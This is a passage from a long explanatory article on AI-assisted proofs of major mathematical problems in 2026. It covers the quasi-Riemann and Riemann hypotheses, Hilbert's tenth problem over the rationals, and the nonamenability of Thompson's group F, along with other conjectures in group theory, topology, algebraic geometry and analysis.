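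| Proof | No zeros with real part above | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 30 September | 0.875 | Zeta, Dirichlet, and finite-order Hecke L-functions over the Eisenstein integers |
| OpenAI, 5 October | 0.9167 | Zeta and Dirichlet |
| Liu | 0.874957 | The same as on 30 September |
| *Amplified moments* | 0.874887 | The same as on 30 September |
| Cureton and Thorner | 0.96875 | Dedekind zeta and finite-order Hecke L-functions for every number field |
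| Ji | 0.9983 | Zeta and the Dedekind zeta function of the Gaussian integers |

Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the "vast majority" of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker version. This is plausible for theorems that only need the error to be smaller than the main term by some fixed power of x, since an exponent of 1/32 then works as well as 1/2.

*Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups and small generators* (2026) removes an unproved hypothesis from a result of Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. They had bounded certain parts of class groups, the structures whose sizes are the class numbers, by assuming a form of the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument needs number fields to have enough small primes of a particular kind, and the theorem of Cureton and Thorner guarantees that they do. In computer science, *Irreducibility Testing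 of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard* (2026) uses the same theorem to find the primes its argument requires.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis helps much less where the exact exponent matters, as it does for the gap between neighbouring primes. For large x, an error of order x^(7/8) guarantees a prime in every interval somewhat longer than x^(7/8), but Roger Baker, Glyn Harman and János Pintz proved in 2001 that intervals of length x^0.525 are enough. At x = 10^24, these lengths are about 10^21 and 4 × 10^12, ignoring constants. *Primes in short intervals assuming the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also notes that the 7/8 version gives considerably less than the full hypothesis.

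Practical uses are also unlikely. Leech and colleagues mention that the theorem makes some algorithms deterministic, such as a common test of whether a number n is prime. But the deterministic test would need to check about (log n)^8 values, instead of (log n)² under the Riemann hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. For a 300-digit number, that is 5 × 10^22 values instead of about half a million. Programs already get a reliable answer by checking a few random values.

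### The full Riemann hypothesis, 20 November

According to SecurityLab, specialists in October saw no clear way to get from 7/8 to 1/2 and did not expect a stronger version of the same technique to prove the full hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a full proof that he had found with Claude, using a different method. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines and covers the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions.

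The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the formal statement and the proof, which several independently written checkers had accepted. By 25 November, a team at Anthropic had shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines. The shorter version also passed every check in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

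Alpöge's proof builds on the October release, but mainly on its separate argument about Siegel zeros rather than on the quasi-Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that his timeline begins on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant" from OpenAI, which is part of the Siegel zeros argument. That argument's conclusion was weaker than what the quasi-Riemann theorem already implied.

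The name refers to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. His method constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated zeros separately, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated zeros, and OpenAI's argument did not use them. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute by linking many theta lifts, operations that use theta functions to turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

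Both proofs therefore use theta functions, but the 7/8 theorem does not appear to be a step in the proof of the full hypothesis. Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from three other results: a main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates about Dirichlet characters.

The November theorem makes the 7/8 boundary obsolete for the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. It also excludes Siegel zeros, guarantees a prime between any two consecutive cubes and makes the primality test with (log n)² values rigorous. Some work based on the earlier theorem became outdated within weeks. For example, *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used the 7/8 boundary to bound the constant, which is now known to be exactly 0.

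The earlier proof is still much easier to understand. Its main idea fits on half a page. Rubinstein's guide to the November proof, a working draft dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), Frank Calegari compared the full proof to a book that mathematicians can now try to read, and wrote that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could begin.

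The quasi-Riemann theorem also covers functions that Alpöge's does not. For example, the Dedekind zeta function of the number field built from the cube root of 2 is ζ(s) multiplied by a Hecke L-function over the Eisenstein integers. The November theorem places the zeros of ζ(s) on the middle line, but the boundary for the zeros of the L-function still comes from the internal model's theorem and small improvements to it. Alpöge expects his method to cover these functions too, with more time.

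## Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers: a proof dated 6 October

OpenAI's manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem has the same date as the October release. Its theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions). The proof relies on two other manuscripts in the release, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed at the time. In November, *A Diophantine definition of $\mathbb{Z}$ in $\mathbb{Q}$* (Bhargava and Burungale, 2026) proved a stronger theorem without using either manuscript.

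### Hilbert's question and the answer of 1970

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method of deciding whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers (the positive and negative whole numbers and zero). For example, x² + y² = 25 has the solution x = 3, y = 4, while x² + y² = 3 has none. Hilbert wanted one method for all such equations, with any number of unknowns. He believed that mathematicians could in principle prove or disprove every statement. Kurt Gödel refuted this in the 1930s, but mathematicians still hoped it might hold for narrower questions, chief among them the tenth problem (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

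A computer can try all combinations of integers in order of size and will find a solution if one exists. If there is none, the search never ends, so the computer needs another way to establish that there is no solution. "No algorithm exists" means that every method either fails to stop or gives a wrong answer for at least one equation. Mathematicians can still settle particular equations with special arguments.

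Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, a program could run the algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicted, making the prediction wrong. To transfer this result to equations, one has to turn each program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops.

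In 1961, Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson came close to describing computations with polynomial equations. They could describe a whole computation by a few enormous integers whose digits record the successive states of the memory. The rules of the program then become arithmetical conditions on these integers. However, their conditions included exponentials such as 2^x, where the exponent is an unknown, and polynomials allow only fixed exponents.

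In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich showed how to replace the exponentials with polynomials, using equations whose integer solutions grow exponentially. The positive integer solutions of x² − 2y² = 1, for example, grow this way. They begin with (3, 2), (17, 12) and (99, 70), and each x is nearly six times the previous one.

For every set of integers that a computer can list, the combined theorem gives a polynomial equation with a parameter a that is solvable exactly when a belongs to the set. For instance, one such equation has a solution if and only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) states that nine unknowns are enough to make the general problem undecidable.

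### Why fractions need a separate proof

The equation x³ + y³ = 6 has a solution in fractions, x = 17/21 and y = 37/21, because 17³ + 37³ = 55,566 = 6 × 21³. It has no solution in integers. The cube of an integer leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so the sum of two cubes can leave 0, 1, 2, 7 or 8, but not 6.

An algorithm for integers would also have worked for fractions, since one can replace each unknown by a quotient of two integers and clear the denominators. An algorithm for fractions wouldn't necessarily work for integers, so the problem for fractions could have been easier. Matiyasevich's method relies on the large gaps between integer solutions, and solutions in fractions fill these gaps. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 also has the solution (9/7, 4/7), and infinitely many others between (3, 2) and (17, 12). An equation that encodes a computation could therefore have a solution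 in fractions that doesn't correspond to any computation.

The standard plan was to find a polynomial F such that a rational number x is an integer exactly when F(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = 0 has a solution in rational numbers y₁ to yₙ. Logicians call this an existential definition of the integers, because it only asks whether suitable values exist. Adding a copy of F = 0 for each unknown would then turn any equation over the integers into a system that has a rational solution exactly when the original equation has an integer solution.

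Some conditions are easy to express this way. A rational number x is at least 0 exactly when it is the sum of four rational squares, and x is nonzero exactly when xw = 1 has a rational solution w. But nobody could find an existential definition of the integers.

Robinson found a definition of the integers in 1949, but it mixed "there exists" with "for all". Bjorn Poonen simplified it in 2009, putting "for all" first and "there exist" after it. Jochen Koenigsmann needed only "for all" in 2016, so an equation can certify that a number is *not* an integer, using at most seven auxiliary unknowns. Koenigsmann's definition does not help with Hilbert's question, because an algorithm for solving equations cannot test a condition on infinitely many values.

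A conjecture Barry Mazur made in 1992 also suggested that the plan could not work. Under this conjecture, the rational solutions of any system of polynomial equations, together with the points they come arbitrarily close to, form only finitely many connected pieces. For x² + y² = 1 they form one piece, the circle, and for x² − 2y² = 1 they form two, the branches of the hyperbola. An existential definition of the integers would give a system whose solutions form infinitely many pieces, at least one for each integer, so Mazur's conjecture implied that no such definition exists.

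Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano extended Matiyasevich's theorem by proving that the problem is undecidable over the ring of integers of every number field. Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman proved the same result independently. One such ring is the set of numbers a + b√2, where a and b are integers. None of these rings contains 1/2, so the result does not apply to the rational numbers.

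### Integers as points on an elliptic curve

The internal model's 62-page proof avoids defining the integers among the rationals, as Leech and colleagues explain. It represents them by points on an elliptic curve instead. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should $\mathbb{Z}$ be Diophantine in $\mathbb{Q}$?*, give the curve, up to a change of variables, as

y² = x³ − (3 − √2)²x,

where x and y have the form a + b√2 with rational a and b. One point on it is R = (1 + √2, 2√2), for which both sides of the equation equal 8.

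Points on an elliptic curve can be added. The line through two points meets the curve at a third point, and the reflection of that third point in the x-axis is the sum of the first two. A point O at infinity serves as zero. Doubling R gives a point P whose x-coordinate is 57/8 − (7/2)√2, and adding P to itself repeatedly gives 2P, 3P and so on. The proof represents the integer n by the point nP, and n is called the index of nP here.

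This works because the curve has rank one, meaning that a single point of infinite order and a few points of finite order generate all its points. Doubling every point on the curve gives exactly the multiples of P. The condition "Q is twice some point on the curve" is a set of polynomial equations, and every Q that satisfies it has an integer index, so an index such as 1/2 cannot occur. The √2 causes no problem because, for rational a and b, a + b√2 = 0 only when both are 0, so each equation splits into two over the rationals.

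Adding integers now means adding points, for which there are polynomial formulas. Multiplication is harder because no simple formula turns mP and nP into mnP. Recognising squares would be enough, since 2mn = (m + n)² − m² − n², but a formula for that is no easier to write down.

### Reading an index with the help of primes

Remainders after division by a prime q can give information about an index. For some primes, an ordinary integer can take the place of √2. For example, 6² = 36 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 17, so either 6 or 17 − 6 = 11 can stand for √2 modulo 17. These two choices turn the original curve into two different curves modulo 17.

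If two multiples of P both reduce to O on one of these curves, the quotient of their values of x/y gives the quotient of their indices modulo q, but not either index. In the version by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, conditions on the second curve force the index of a reference point to leave the same remainder as 4, and the index of a test point to leave the same remainder as 4n. Dividing the test point's index by the reference point's on the first curve then gives n modulo q. Bhargava and Burungale credit OpenAI's manuscript with this comparison between a curve and its conjugate, the curve obtained by replacing √2 with −√2.

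Stating conditions about remainders normally requires a way to recognise integers. The proof uses a weaker test, which rejects any fraction whose denominator contains some odd prime an odd number of times. Every integer passes, 1/3 fails, and 1/9 may pass. To check that 5 does not divide the denominator of a number a, the proof applies the test to 5a². If a is 1/5, then 5a² is also 1/5, which fails. If a is 1/3, then 5a² is 5/9, whose denominator contains 3 twice, so the 3 does not make it fail.

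A polynomial equation can carry out such a test. Bhargava and Burungale use

(1 − c)(s⁴ − c²)(t⁴ − c²) = z²,

where c is the number under test and s, t and z are unknown fractions. Suppose c = 1/3. Then 1 − c is 2/3, with a single 3 in its denominator. The number of threes in s⁴ is a multiple of four, while 1/9 has two in its denominator, so they cannot cancel, and s⁴ − 1/9 contains an even number of threes. The same is true of t⁴ − 1/9. The whole product therefore contains an odd number of threes and cannot be a square, whatever s and t are.

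Thanases Pheidas proposed the main parts of this strategy in 2000: a curve of rank one, divisibility conditions and the test for denominators. Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that OpenAI's manuscript does not cite him. The advisory group had asked companies to cite earlier work of this kind.

### How the proof excludes false solutions

The conditions give information about only finitely many primes, so a wrong answer might satisfy them by accident. The proof prevents this with a height estimate. The height of a fraction is the logarithm of its numerator or denominator, whichever is larger in absolute value, so it is roughly proportional to the number of digits in the larger one.

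Bhargava and Burungale's version is easier to follow. Suppose the points n₁P and n₂P satisfy all the conditions for "n₂ is the square of n₁", but n₂ ≠ n₁². The conditions force many primes to divide the difference n₁² − n₂, each at least 24 times. By the height estimate, fractions of large height involve primes with a large product. Since the difference is not zero, no number larger than the difference can divide it, which limits the heights of all the fractions in the conditions.

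But these fractions include parts of the coordinates of m₀n₁P and m₀n₂P, where m₀ is a fixed integer. The height of a multiple of P grows with the square of its index, so multiplying the index by 100 gives the coordinates about 10,000 times as many digits. If m₀ is large enough, these heights exceed the limit, which is a contradiction.

According to Sun's *$\mathbb Z$ is diophantine over $\mathbb Q$ with 26 unknowns* (2026), OpenAI's proof also uses compactness, a theorem of logic. If an infinite list of conditions has no common solution, compactness guarantees that some finite part of the list has none either, but it does not identify that part. This is presumably why the construction gives no bound on the number of unknowns, a limitation acknowledged in OpenAI's manuscript.

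### The two supporting theorems

Three steps in the argument would follow from well-known conjectures. Kozachinskiy and colleagues wrote a proof that assumes all three, partly to help other mathematicians understand the internal model's proof, which assumes none of them.

| What the proof needs | Conjecture that would provide it | What OpenAI uses | What Bhargava and Burungale use |
|---|---|---|---|
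| Rational points on certain elliptic curves | Finiteness of Shafarevich–Tate groups, for the prime 2 | The 2-converse theorem | A criterion by Tian, Yuan and Zhang (2017) |
| Large fractions involve primes with a large product | The abc conjecture | A weaker estimate, based on Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2 | A theorem of von Känel and Kret (2023) |
| Primes in prescribed patterns | Dickson's conjecture | A version of the Green–Tao theorem and a sieve | The Green–Tao theorem |

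The first supporting manuscript proves the 2-converse theorem for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion, meaning curves with a rational point other than O that gives O when doubled. The main proof needs this theorem because its denominator test must accept the right numbers as well as reject the wrong ones. The test accepts a number when the test equation has a solution, and finding one reduces to finding rational points on other elliptic curves.

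Mathematicians can calculate an upper limit for the number of independent rational points on an elliptic curve from its Selmer group, which records solutions in the real numbers and modulo powers of primes. The limit can be too high, because some equations have solutions of these kinds but none in rational numbers. If we exclude x = y = z = 0, a classic example is 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0. The Shafarevich–Tate group measures how many such equations are associated with an elliptic curve.

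Sun states the consequence that the proof needs. If the curve has rational two-torsion and the Selmer group for the powers of 2 allows at most one independent point, then the Shafarevich–Tate group is finite. If the Selmer group allows exactly one, that point also exists. The word "converse" refers to theorems from the 1980s by Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin, which determine the number of independent points from the behaviour of the curve's L-function. A converse theorem uses the Selmer group to draw conclusions about the L-function.

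The second manuscript concerns a conjecture by Jean-Marc Fontaine and Mazur about Galois representations, which use matrices to describe the symmetries of algebraic numbers. Elliptic curves are one source of these representations. In two dimensions, the conjecture predicts that representations with certain properties come from modular forms, which are highly symmetrical functions. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing such a link for a large class of elliptic curves. OpenAI's manuscript treats representations whose matrix entries are 2-adic numbers, which one can approximate by remainders after division by 2, 4, 8 and so on. The prime 2 often needs separate treatment because many arguments rely on 1 and −1 leaving different remainders, which they don't after division by 2.

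OpenAI uses this theorem for its height estimate. A modular form has a level, a number built from certain primes, and each level has only finitely many forms of the relevant type. Linking a fraction to a modular form can therefore limit the fraction's size in terms of those primes.

The abc conjecture would give a much stronger limit. It states that if a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, c cannot be much larger than the product of the distinct primes that divide them. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, with a product of only 30, and the conjecture limits how extreme such cases can be. Kozachinskiy and colleagues call OpenAI's estimate exponentially weaker. If the relevant primes have a product of 1,000, the abc conjecture would limit the numerator and denominator in their argument to about a million, ignoring constants. The estimate that Bhargava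 and Burungale use would allow them on the order of 10⁷² digits. That is still enough, because each prime can be required to divide the difference 24 times.

Leech and colleagues described both supporting results as unconfirmed on 10 October, when OpenAI had withdrawn three other proofs from the release. In November, Bhargava and Burungale still called them results that OpenAI had "announced". Sun relied on the 2-converse theorem but did not try to re-prove its hardest parts. No specialist appears to have published a verdict on either manuscript. The conditional paper by Kozachinskiy and colleagues supports the overall strategy, because it reaches a stronger conclusion by a similar route. But it uses conjectures in place of the two theorems, so it provides no evidence for the theorems themselves.

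### An existential definition of the integers

The gap in the evidence no longer matters for the rational numbers, because mathematicians found other ways to fill it. On 5 November, two AI-generated preprints proposed an existential definition of the integers, a goal that OpenAI's proof had avoided. One, by S. Farhangi, depends on OpenAI's three manuscripts being correct. The other, by E. Glazer, is self-contained. Bhargava and Burungale's November paper cites OpenAI's approach as its inspiration but replaces both supporting theorems with published work by other mathematicians. Burungale became interested when the number theorist Alex Smith told him about OpenAI's use of the 2-converse theorem.

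Bhargava and Burungale can choose curves of the form y² = x³ − n²x for which the criterion of Tian, Yuan and Zhang guarantees a point, so they do not need a theorem about every elliptic curve with two-torsion. For example, the curve with n = 21 contains the point (28, 98). They also use a different curve to represent the integers, with √13 in place of √2.

The definition uses the fact that if q = m/n in lowest terms is not an integer, it lies at least 1/n away from every integer. For example, 17/5 is 2/5 away from 3. So if q lies in an interval that contains an integer and is shorter than 1/n, q must be that integer. The equations cannot refer to n directly, but the height estimate limits n in terms of the numerator of an auxiliary fraction u. The equations therefore require the interval to be short enough for any n within that limit. The ends of the interval and the number u come from points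 on the elliptic curve. Whether the ends and u meet the requirements depends only on the indices of those points, which are integers, so the theorem of 1970 shows that polynomial equations can express these requirements too.

This theorem gives a second proof that no algorithm can solve Hilbert's problem for the rationals, and it has consequences that do not follow from OpenAI's theorem alone. The definition disproves Mazur's conjecture and shows that the problem remains undecidable for equations of degree four in some fixed number of unknowns. Kozachinskiy and colleagues add that some questions about rational solutions are harder still. Even a hypothetical device that could tell whether any given program stops would not be enough to decide whether the rational points of an algebraic variety are dense in it, meaning that every polynomial equation that holds at all of those points also holds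 on the whole variety.

Later work has reduced the number of unknowns. A definition by G. Conant and colleagues used 221 auxiliary unknowns, and Sun lowered this to 26, or 16 if the abc conjecture is true. Applying the 26-unknown definition to the nine unknowns of the integer problem would give an undecidable problem with 9 + 9 × 26 = 243 rational unknowns. Sun encodes the computation more directly and needs only 38.

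The figure of 38 still depends on OpenAI's 2-converse theorem. An error in that theorem would put the figure in doubt, although the problem for rational numbers would remain undecidable. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026), which studies number systems such as the numbers a + b√3 with rational a and b, also uses the theorem in one step. Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, reach a negative answer for every quadratic field by a different method, but they assume a version of the abc conjecture.

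## Results in geometry, topology, algebra, analysis and combinatorics

The October release includes some of the best-known open problems in group theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Xiaolei Wu said he found "almost all the major open problems in my field" in that part of the list. The first he named was whether Thompson's group F is amenable.

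### Thompson's group F

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is amenable if one can give each subset a share between 0 and 1 so that the whole group has share 1, the shares of separate subsets add up, and multiplying a subset by an element of the group leaves its share unchanged. The integers under addition are amenable. The even and odd numbers each have share 1/2, because adding 1 turns one set into the other.

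The free group on two generators a and b is not amenable. Its elements are strings of a, b and their inverses in which nothing cancels. Multiplying all the strings that start with a⁻¹ by a on the left gives exactly the strings that don't start with a. If the group were amenable, the strings starting with a and those starting with a⁻¹ would have a combined share of 1. The same is true for b and b⁻¹. But the four sets don't overlap, so their shares would add up to 2, which is more than the whole group's share of 1.

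For decades, mathematicians asked whether every nonamenable group contains a free group on two generators. Alexander Ol'shanskii found the first counterexample in 1980. Matthew Brin and Craig Squier proved in 1985 that Thompson's group F contains no such free group, so F had to be either amenable or another counterexample.

The elements of F are ways of stretching and compressing the interval from 0 to 1. Each consists of finitely many straight pieces whose slopes are powers of 2, and the pieces meet at fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. For example, one element compresses [0, 1/2] to [0, 1/4], shifts [1/2, 3/4] to [1/4, 1/2] and stretches [3/4, 1] to [1/2, 1]. Richard Thompson was the first to consider whether F is amenable, and Ross Geoghegan popularized the question. Several mathematicians announced proofs of amenability or non-amenability that turned out to have gaps.

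The internal model proved that F is not amenable, in a manuscript dated 23 September. Three weeks later, *A note on the proof of nonamenability of F* (Kim and Lodha, 2026) gave a simplified version of the proof, a few pages long and written without AI. The theorem therefore no longer depends on OpenAI's manuscript, and the simplified proof is short enough to follow here.

Suppose F were amenable. By an earlier theorem, one could then also assign shares to collections of finite sets of fractions between 0 and 1 whose denominators are powers of 2. Moving the fractions by an element of F would not change these shares. For any finite list of these fractions, the collection of all sets containing the whole list would have share 1.

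Next, choose two separate intervals, such as I₀ = [1/8, 1/4] and I₁ = [1/2, 3/4], and take a finite set P. Stretching I₀ to [0, 1] turns the part of P inside I₀ into a new set P₀. Doing the same with I₁ gives P₁. The same procedure turns P₀ into P₀₀ and P₀₁, and P₁ into P₁₀ and P₁₁.

The surprising ingredient is a map f that Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld published in 1983. It sends a ball in infinite-dimensional space into itself, moves every point by at least a fixed distance δ, and stretches distances by less than a factor of √2. In a finite number of dimensions there is no such map, because every continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The proof uses f to assign a point c(P) of the ball to each finite set P:

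c(P) = f((c(P₀) + c(P₁))/2)

if P has points in both intervals, and c(P) = 0 otherwise. The definition refers to itself, but P₀ and P₁ have fewer points than P, so the calculation always ends.

F contains elements that carry any two of the small intervals corresponding to the points c(P₀₀), c(P₀₁), c(P₁₀) and c(P₁₁) to I₀ and I₁. Every pair of these four points therefore has the same average squared distance q as c(P₀) and c(P₁). On average, the four points behave like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where the midpoints of opposite edges are closer together than the corners by a factor of √2. The average squared distance between the midpoint of c(P₀₀) and c(P₀₁) and the midpoint of c(P₁₀) and c(P₁₁) is therefore q/2.

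Applying f to these two midpoints gives c(P₀) and c(P₁), whose average squared distance is again q. But f stretches distances by a factor of less than √2. If the factor is at most 1.4, for example, then q is at most 1.4² × q/2 = 0.98q, so q must be 0. All the points then coincide on average, including c(P₁) and the midpoint that f maps to it. This is impossible, because f moves every point by at least δ. So F is not amenable.

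Xie found no earlier use of such a map in a question about amenability. The argument relies on very few properties of F, and Kim and Lodha extend it to any group generated by seven permutations that rearrange copies of a set in a similar way.

Fujiwara (2026), in *Thompson's group F is not weakly amenable*, deduces from the theorem that F also fails weak amenability, a looser condition that free groups satisfy. The question also mattered for operator algebras because a group is amenable exactly when a certain algebra built from it is "nuclear", meaning that finite matrices approximate it well. Bruce and Geffen (2026), in *C\*-selflessness and Z-stability for Thompson's group F*, prove two further properties of this algebra. They also report a recent proof that F is sofic, meaning that finite permutations can approximate the group even though it isn't amenable.

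### Kaplansky's and Boone and Higman's conjectures

The release also contains counterexamples to two of Irving Kaplansky's conjectures about group algebras. A group algebra consists of sums such as 3g + 2h, where g and h are elements of a group, and these sums multiply like polynomials. Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture is that if ab = 1 in such an algebra, then ba = 1.

This can fail for other kinds of operations. Putting a 0 at the front of an infinite list and then deleting the first entry leaves the list unchanged, but doing these in the reverse order replaces the original first entry with 0.

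Kaplansky proved his conjecture when the coefficients are ordinary numbers, but it remained open for other systems, such as arithmetic modulo 2. In 2004 Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó proved it for every sofic group. The internal model's counterexample must therefore involve a non-sofic group. Nobody knew whether such groups existed until Astra proved in August that they do.

Wu and Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, singled out the Boone–Higman conjecture from the 1970s. It concerns the word problem, the problem of finding an algorithm that decides whether a product of a group's generators equals 1. William Boone and Graham Higman conjectured that a finitely generated group has such an algorithm exactly when it is a subgroup of a finitely presented simple group. A group is finitely presented if a finite list of equations defines it, and simple if adding any equation that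 doesn't already hold reduces it to the group with one element.

One direction is easy. To test whether a product equals 1 in a finitely presented simple group, a computer runs two searches at once. The first looks for a derivation that the product equals 1. The second adds that equation to the group's relations and looks for a derivation that every element then equals 1. One search must succeed. The internal model proved the other direction, which is much harder because it requires constructing a suitable simple group for every group with a solvable word problem. Wu was surprised that this simple group could also satisfy a strong finiteness condition called type F∞.

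### The Borel conjecture in four dimensions

In 1953 Armand Borel asked whether loops determine the shape of certain spaces. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if their points can be matched continuously in both directions. A space's fundamental group records its loops and how they combine. On the surface of a doughnut, for example, a loop can go around the hole, go through it, or combine the two in any way.

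In general, loops are not enough to identify a space. One can shrink every loop to a point both on the four-dimensional sphere and on the product of two ordinary spheres, but these spaces are different. Borel's question excludes such cases by considering only aspherical spaces, in which every sphere of dimension two or more can also shrink to a point. The conjecture named after him states that two closed aspherical manifolds with the same fundamental group are always topologically the same. (A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space of some dimension near every point, and a closed one is finite in extent and has no edge.)

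The conjecture is true in up to three dimensions. In five or more, mathematicians have proved it for large classes of fundamental groups by cutting manifolds apart and gluing them back together. In four dimensions, these methods work only for a more restricted class. Wu singled out the model's four-dimensional counterexample, which settles the question in that dimension but leaves the conjecture open in higher ones.

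In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer wrote that he recognised a favourite trick of his in two of the geometric results, 207 and 335. The trick, which comes from ergodic theory, replaces a manifold with a measurable object made of many layers. Sauer had used it in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert then extended that work in another paper. He was stunned to find both papers applied to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

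### The Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties

William Hodge's 1950 question is about shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Further equations define smaller shapes inside them, such as a curve on a surface. Each smaller shape has a class, which roughly records how it winds around the holes of the larger one. A class that comes from polynomial equations always passes a certain test based on calculus. Hodge conjectured the converse, that every class that passes the test is a combination of classes that come from polynomial equations, with fractions as coefficients.

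Solomon Lefschetz had already proved this in the 1920s for smaller shapes with one dimension less than the larger one. The conjecture therefore holds in up to three complex dimensions, and the difficulties begin in four.

Abelian varieties generalise elliptic curves to higher dimensions, and their points can be added in a similar way. An abelian variety has complex multiplication (CM) if it has as many extra symmetries as possible. The elliptic curve y² = x³ − x is a one-dimensional example. Replacing x with −x and y with iy changes the sign of both sides, so it takes every solution to a solution. A typical elliptic curve has no symmetry of this kind.

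The best earlier result, which Eyal Markman announced in 2025, covered all abelian varieties of dimension four, with or without complex multiplication (CM). The internal model's theorem covers every dimension, but only for CM varieties. Although these are rare among abelian varieties, James Milne showed in 1999 that this case would imply the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields.

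According to Xie, the proof uses a family of spaces, varying part of the complex structure while keeping a theta series fixed. The argument depends on a particular integral remaining nonzero. A final approximation step yields the rational coefficients the conjecture requires. This theorem, unlike the one on F, has no Lean certificate, so confirming it depends entirely on specialists reading the manuscript.

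### Mahler's conjecture on convex bodies

Kurt Mahler's 1939 conjecture concerns convex bodies, which are solid shapes without dents or holes, and their polar bodies. The polar body of a convex body consists of all points y for which x · y is at most 1 for every point x in the original, where x · y is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. Enlarging a body shrinks its polar body.

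In the plane, the square with corners (±1, ±1) has area 4. Its polar body is the diamond with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), which has area 2, so the product of the two areas is 8. A disc of radius 1 is its own polar body, so its product is π², or about 9.87. Doubling the square's side lengths multiplies its area by 4 and divides the diamond's area by 4, so the product stays at 8.

Mathematicians have long known that balls and other ellipsoids give the largest product for symmetric bodies, those that contain −x whenever they contain x. Mahler conjectured that cubes give the smallest, 4ⁿ/n! in n dimensions. For bodies without this symmetry, the conjectured minimum is that of a simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle. A triangle with its centre of gravity at the origin gives 27/4, or 6.75.

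Mahler proved the two-dimensional case. In 2020, Hiroshi Iriyeh and Masataka Shibata published a proof for symmetric bodies in three dimensions. In higher dimensions, Greg Kuperberg had proved a lower bound within a factor of roughly (4/π)ⁿ of the conjectured value, which is about 11 for n = 10.

The internal model proved both versions in every dimension. A symmetric body is an intersection of strips, where a strip is the set of points between two parallel planes. Xie explains that the proof replaces each strip with a lens-shaped region of the complex plane, using a construction that Renan Gross published in 2019. A particle moving at random from the centre of such a region is equally likely to first reach the boundary at any horizontal coordinate in the permitted range. This turns the product of the two volumes into a sum of probabilities, each belonging to a simplex, and these simplices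 fit together inside the polar body. Xie considers this identity new and the rest of the proof a combination of known methods. The Lean certificate covers only symmetric bodies, so the general theorem has less support.

### Kakeya sets in three and four dimensions

The Kakeya conjecture states that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have full dimension, even though Abram Besicovitch showed about a century ago that such a set in the plane can have zero area.

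Here, a set has dimension d if halving the width of the small cubes used to cover it multiplies the number needed by about 2^d. For a solid body in four-dimensional space, the factor is 16. Roy Davies proved the conjecture in the plane in 1971, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in three-dimensional space in 2025. In four dimensions, Nets Katz and Zahl had proved only that the dimension is at least 3.059, which corresponds to a factor of about 8.3.

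The internal model proved that Kakeya sets, which contain a unit line segment in every direction, have dimension 4 in four-dimensional space. In three dimensions, it strengthened Wang and Zahl's theorem by proving the maximal version of the Kakeya conjecture, which limits how much thin tubes pointing in different directions can overlap. This version is stronger because it applies even to sets that contain only a small part of each tube.

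The three-dimensional proof studies how the worst possible overlap depends on several parameters. The worst cases form a surface, and the proof finds a point where this surface has well-defined slopes. Xie writes that these slopes determine what a worst arrangement of tubes looks like there. A bound from information theory shows that no such arrangement exists. The four-dimensional proof excludes bad arrangements with a new method, based on fitting quadratic surfaces locally, that replaces an older one.

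Neither proof had a Lean certificate, but that became less important on 26 October, when OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture about waves, with a Lean version. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

### Hadwiger, Borsuk and Erdős

Hugo Hadwiger conjectured in 1943 that if a network needs t colours to give linked points different colours, one can reduce it to t points that are all linked to each other. The permitted steps are deleting points or links and merging two linked points into one. A ring of five points, for example, needs three colours, and two mergers turn it into a triangle.

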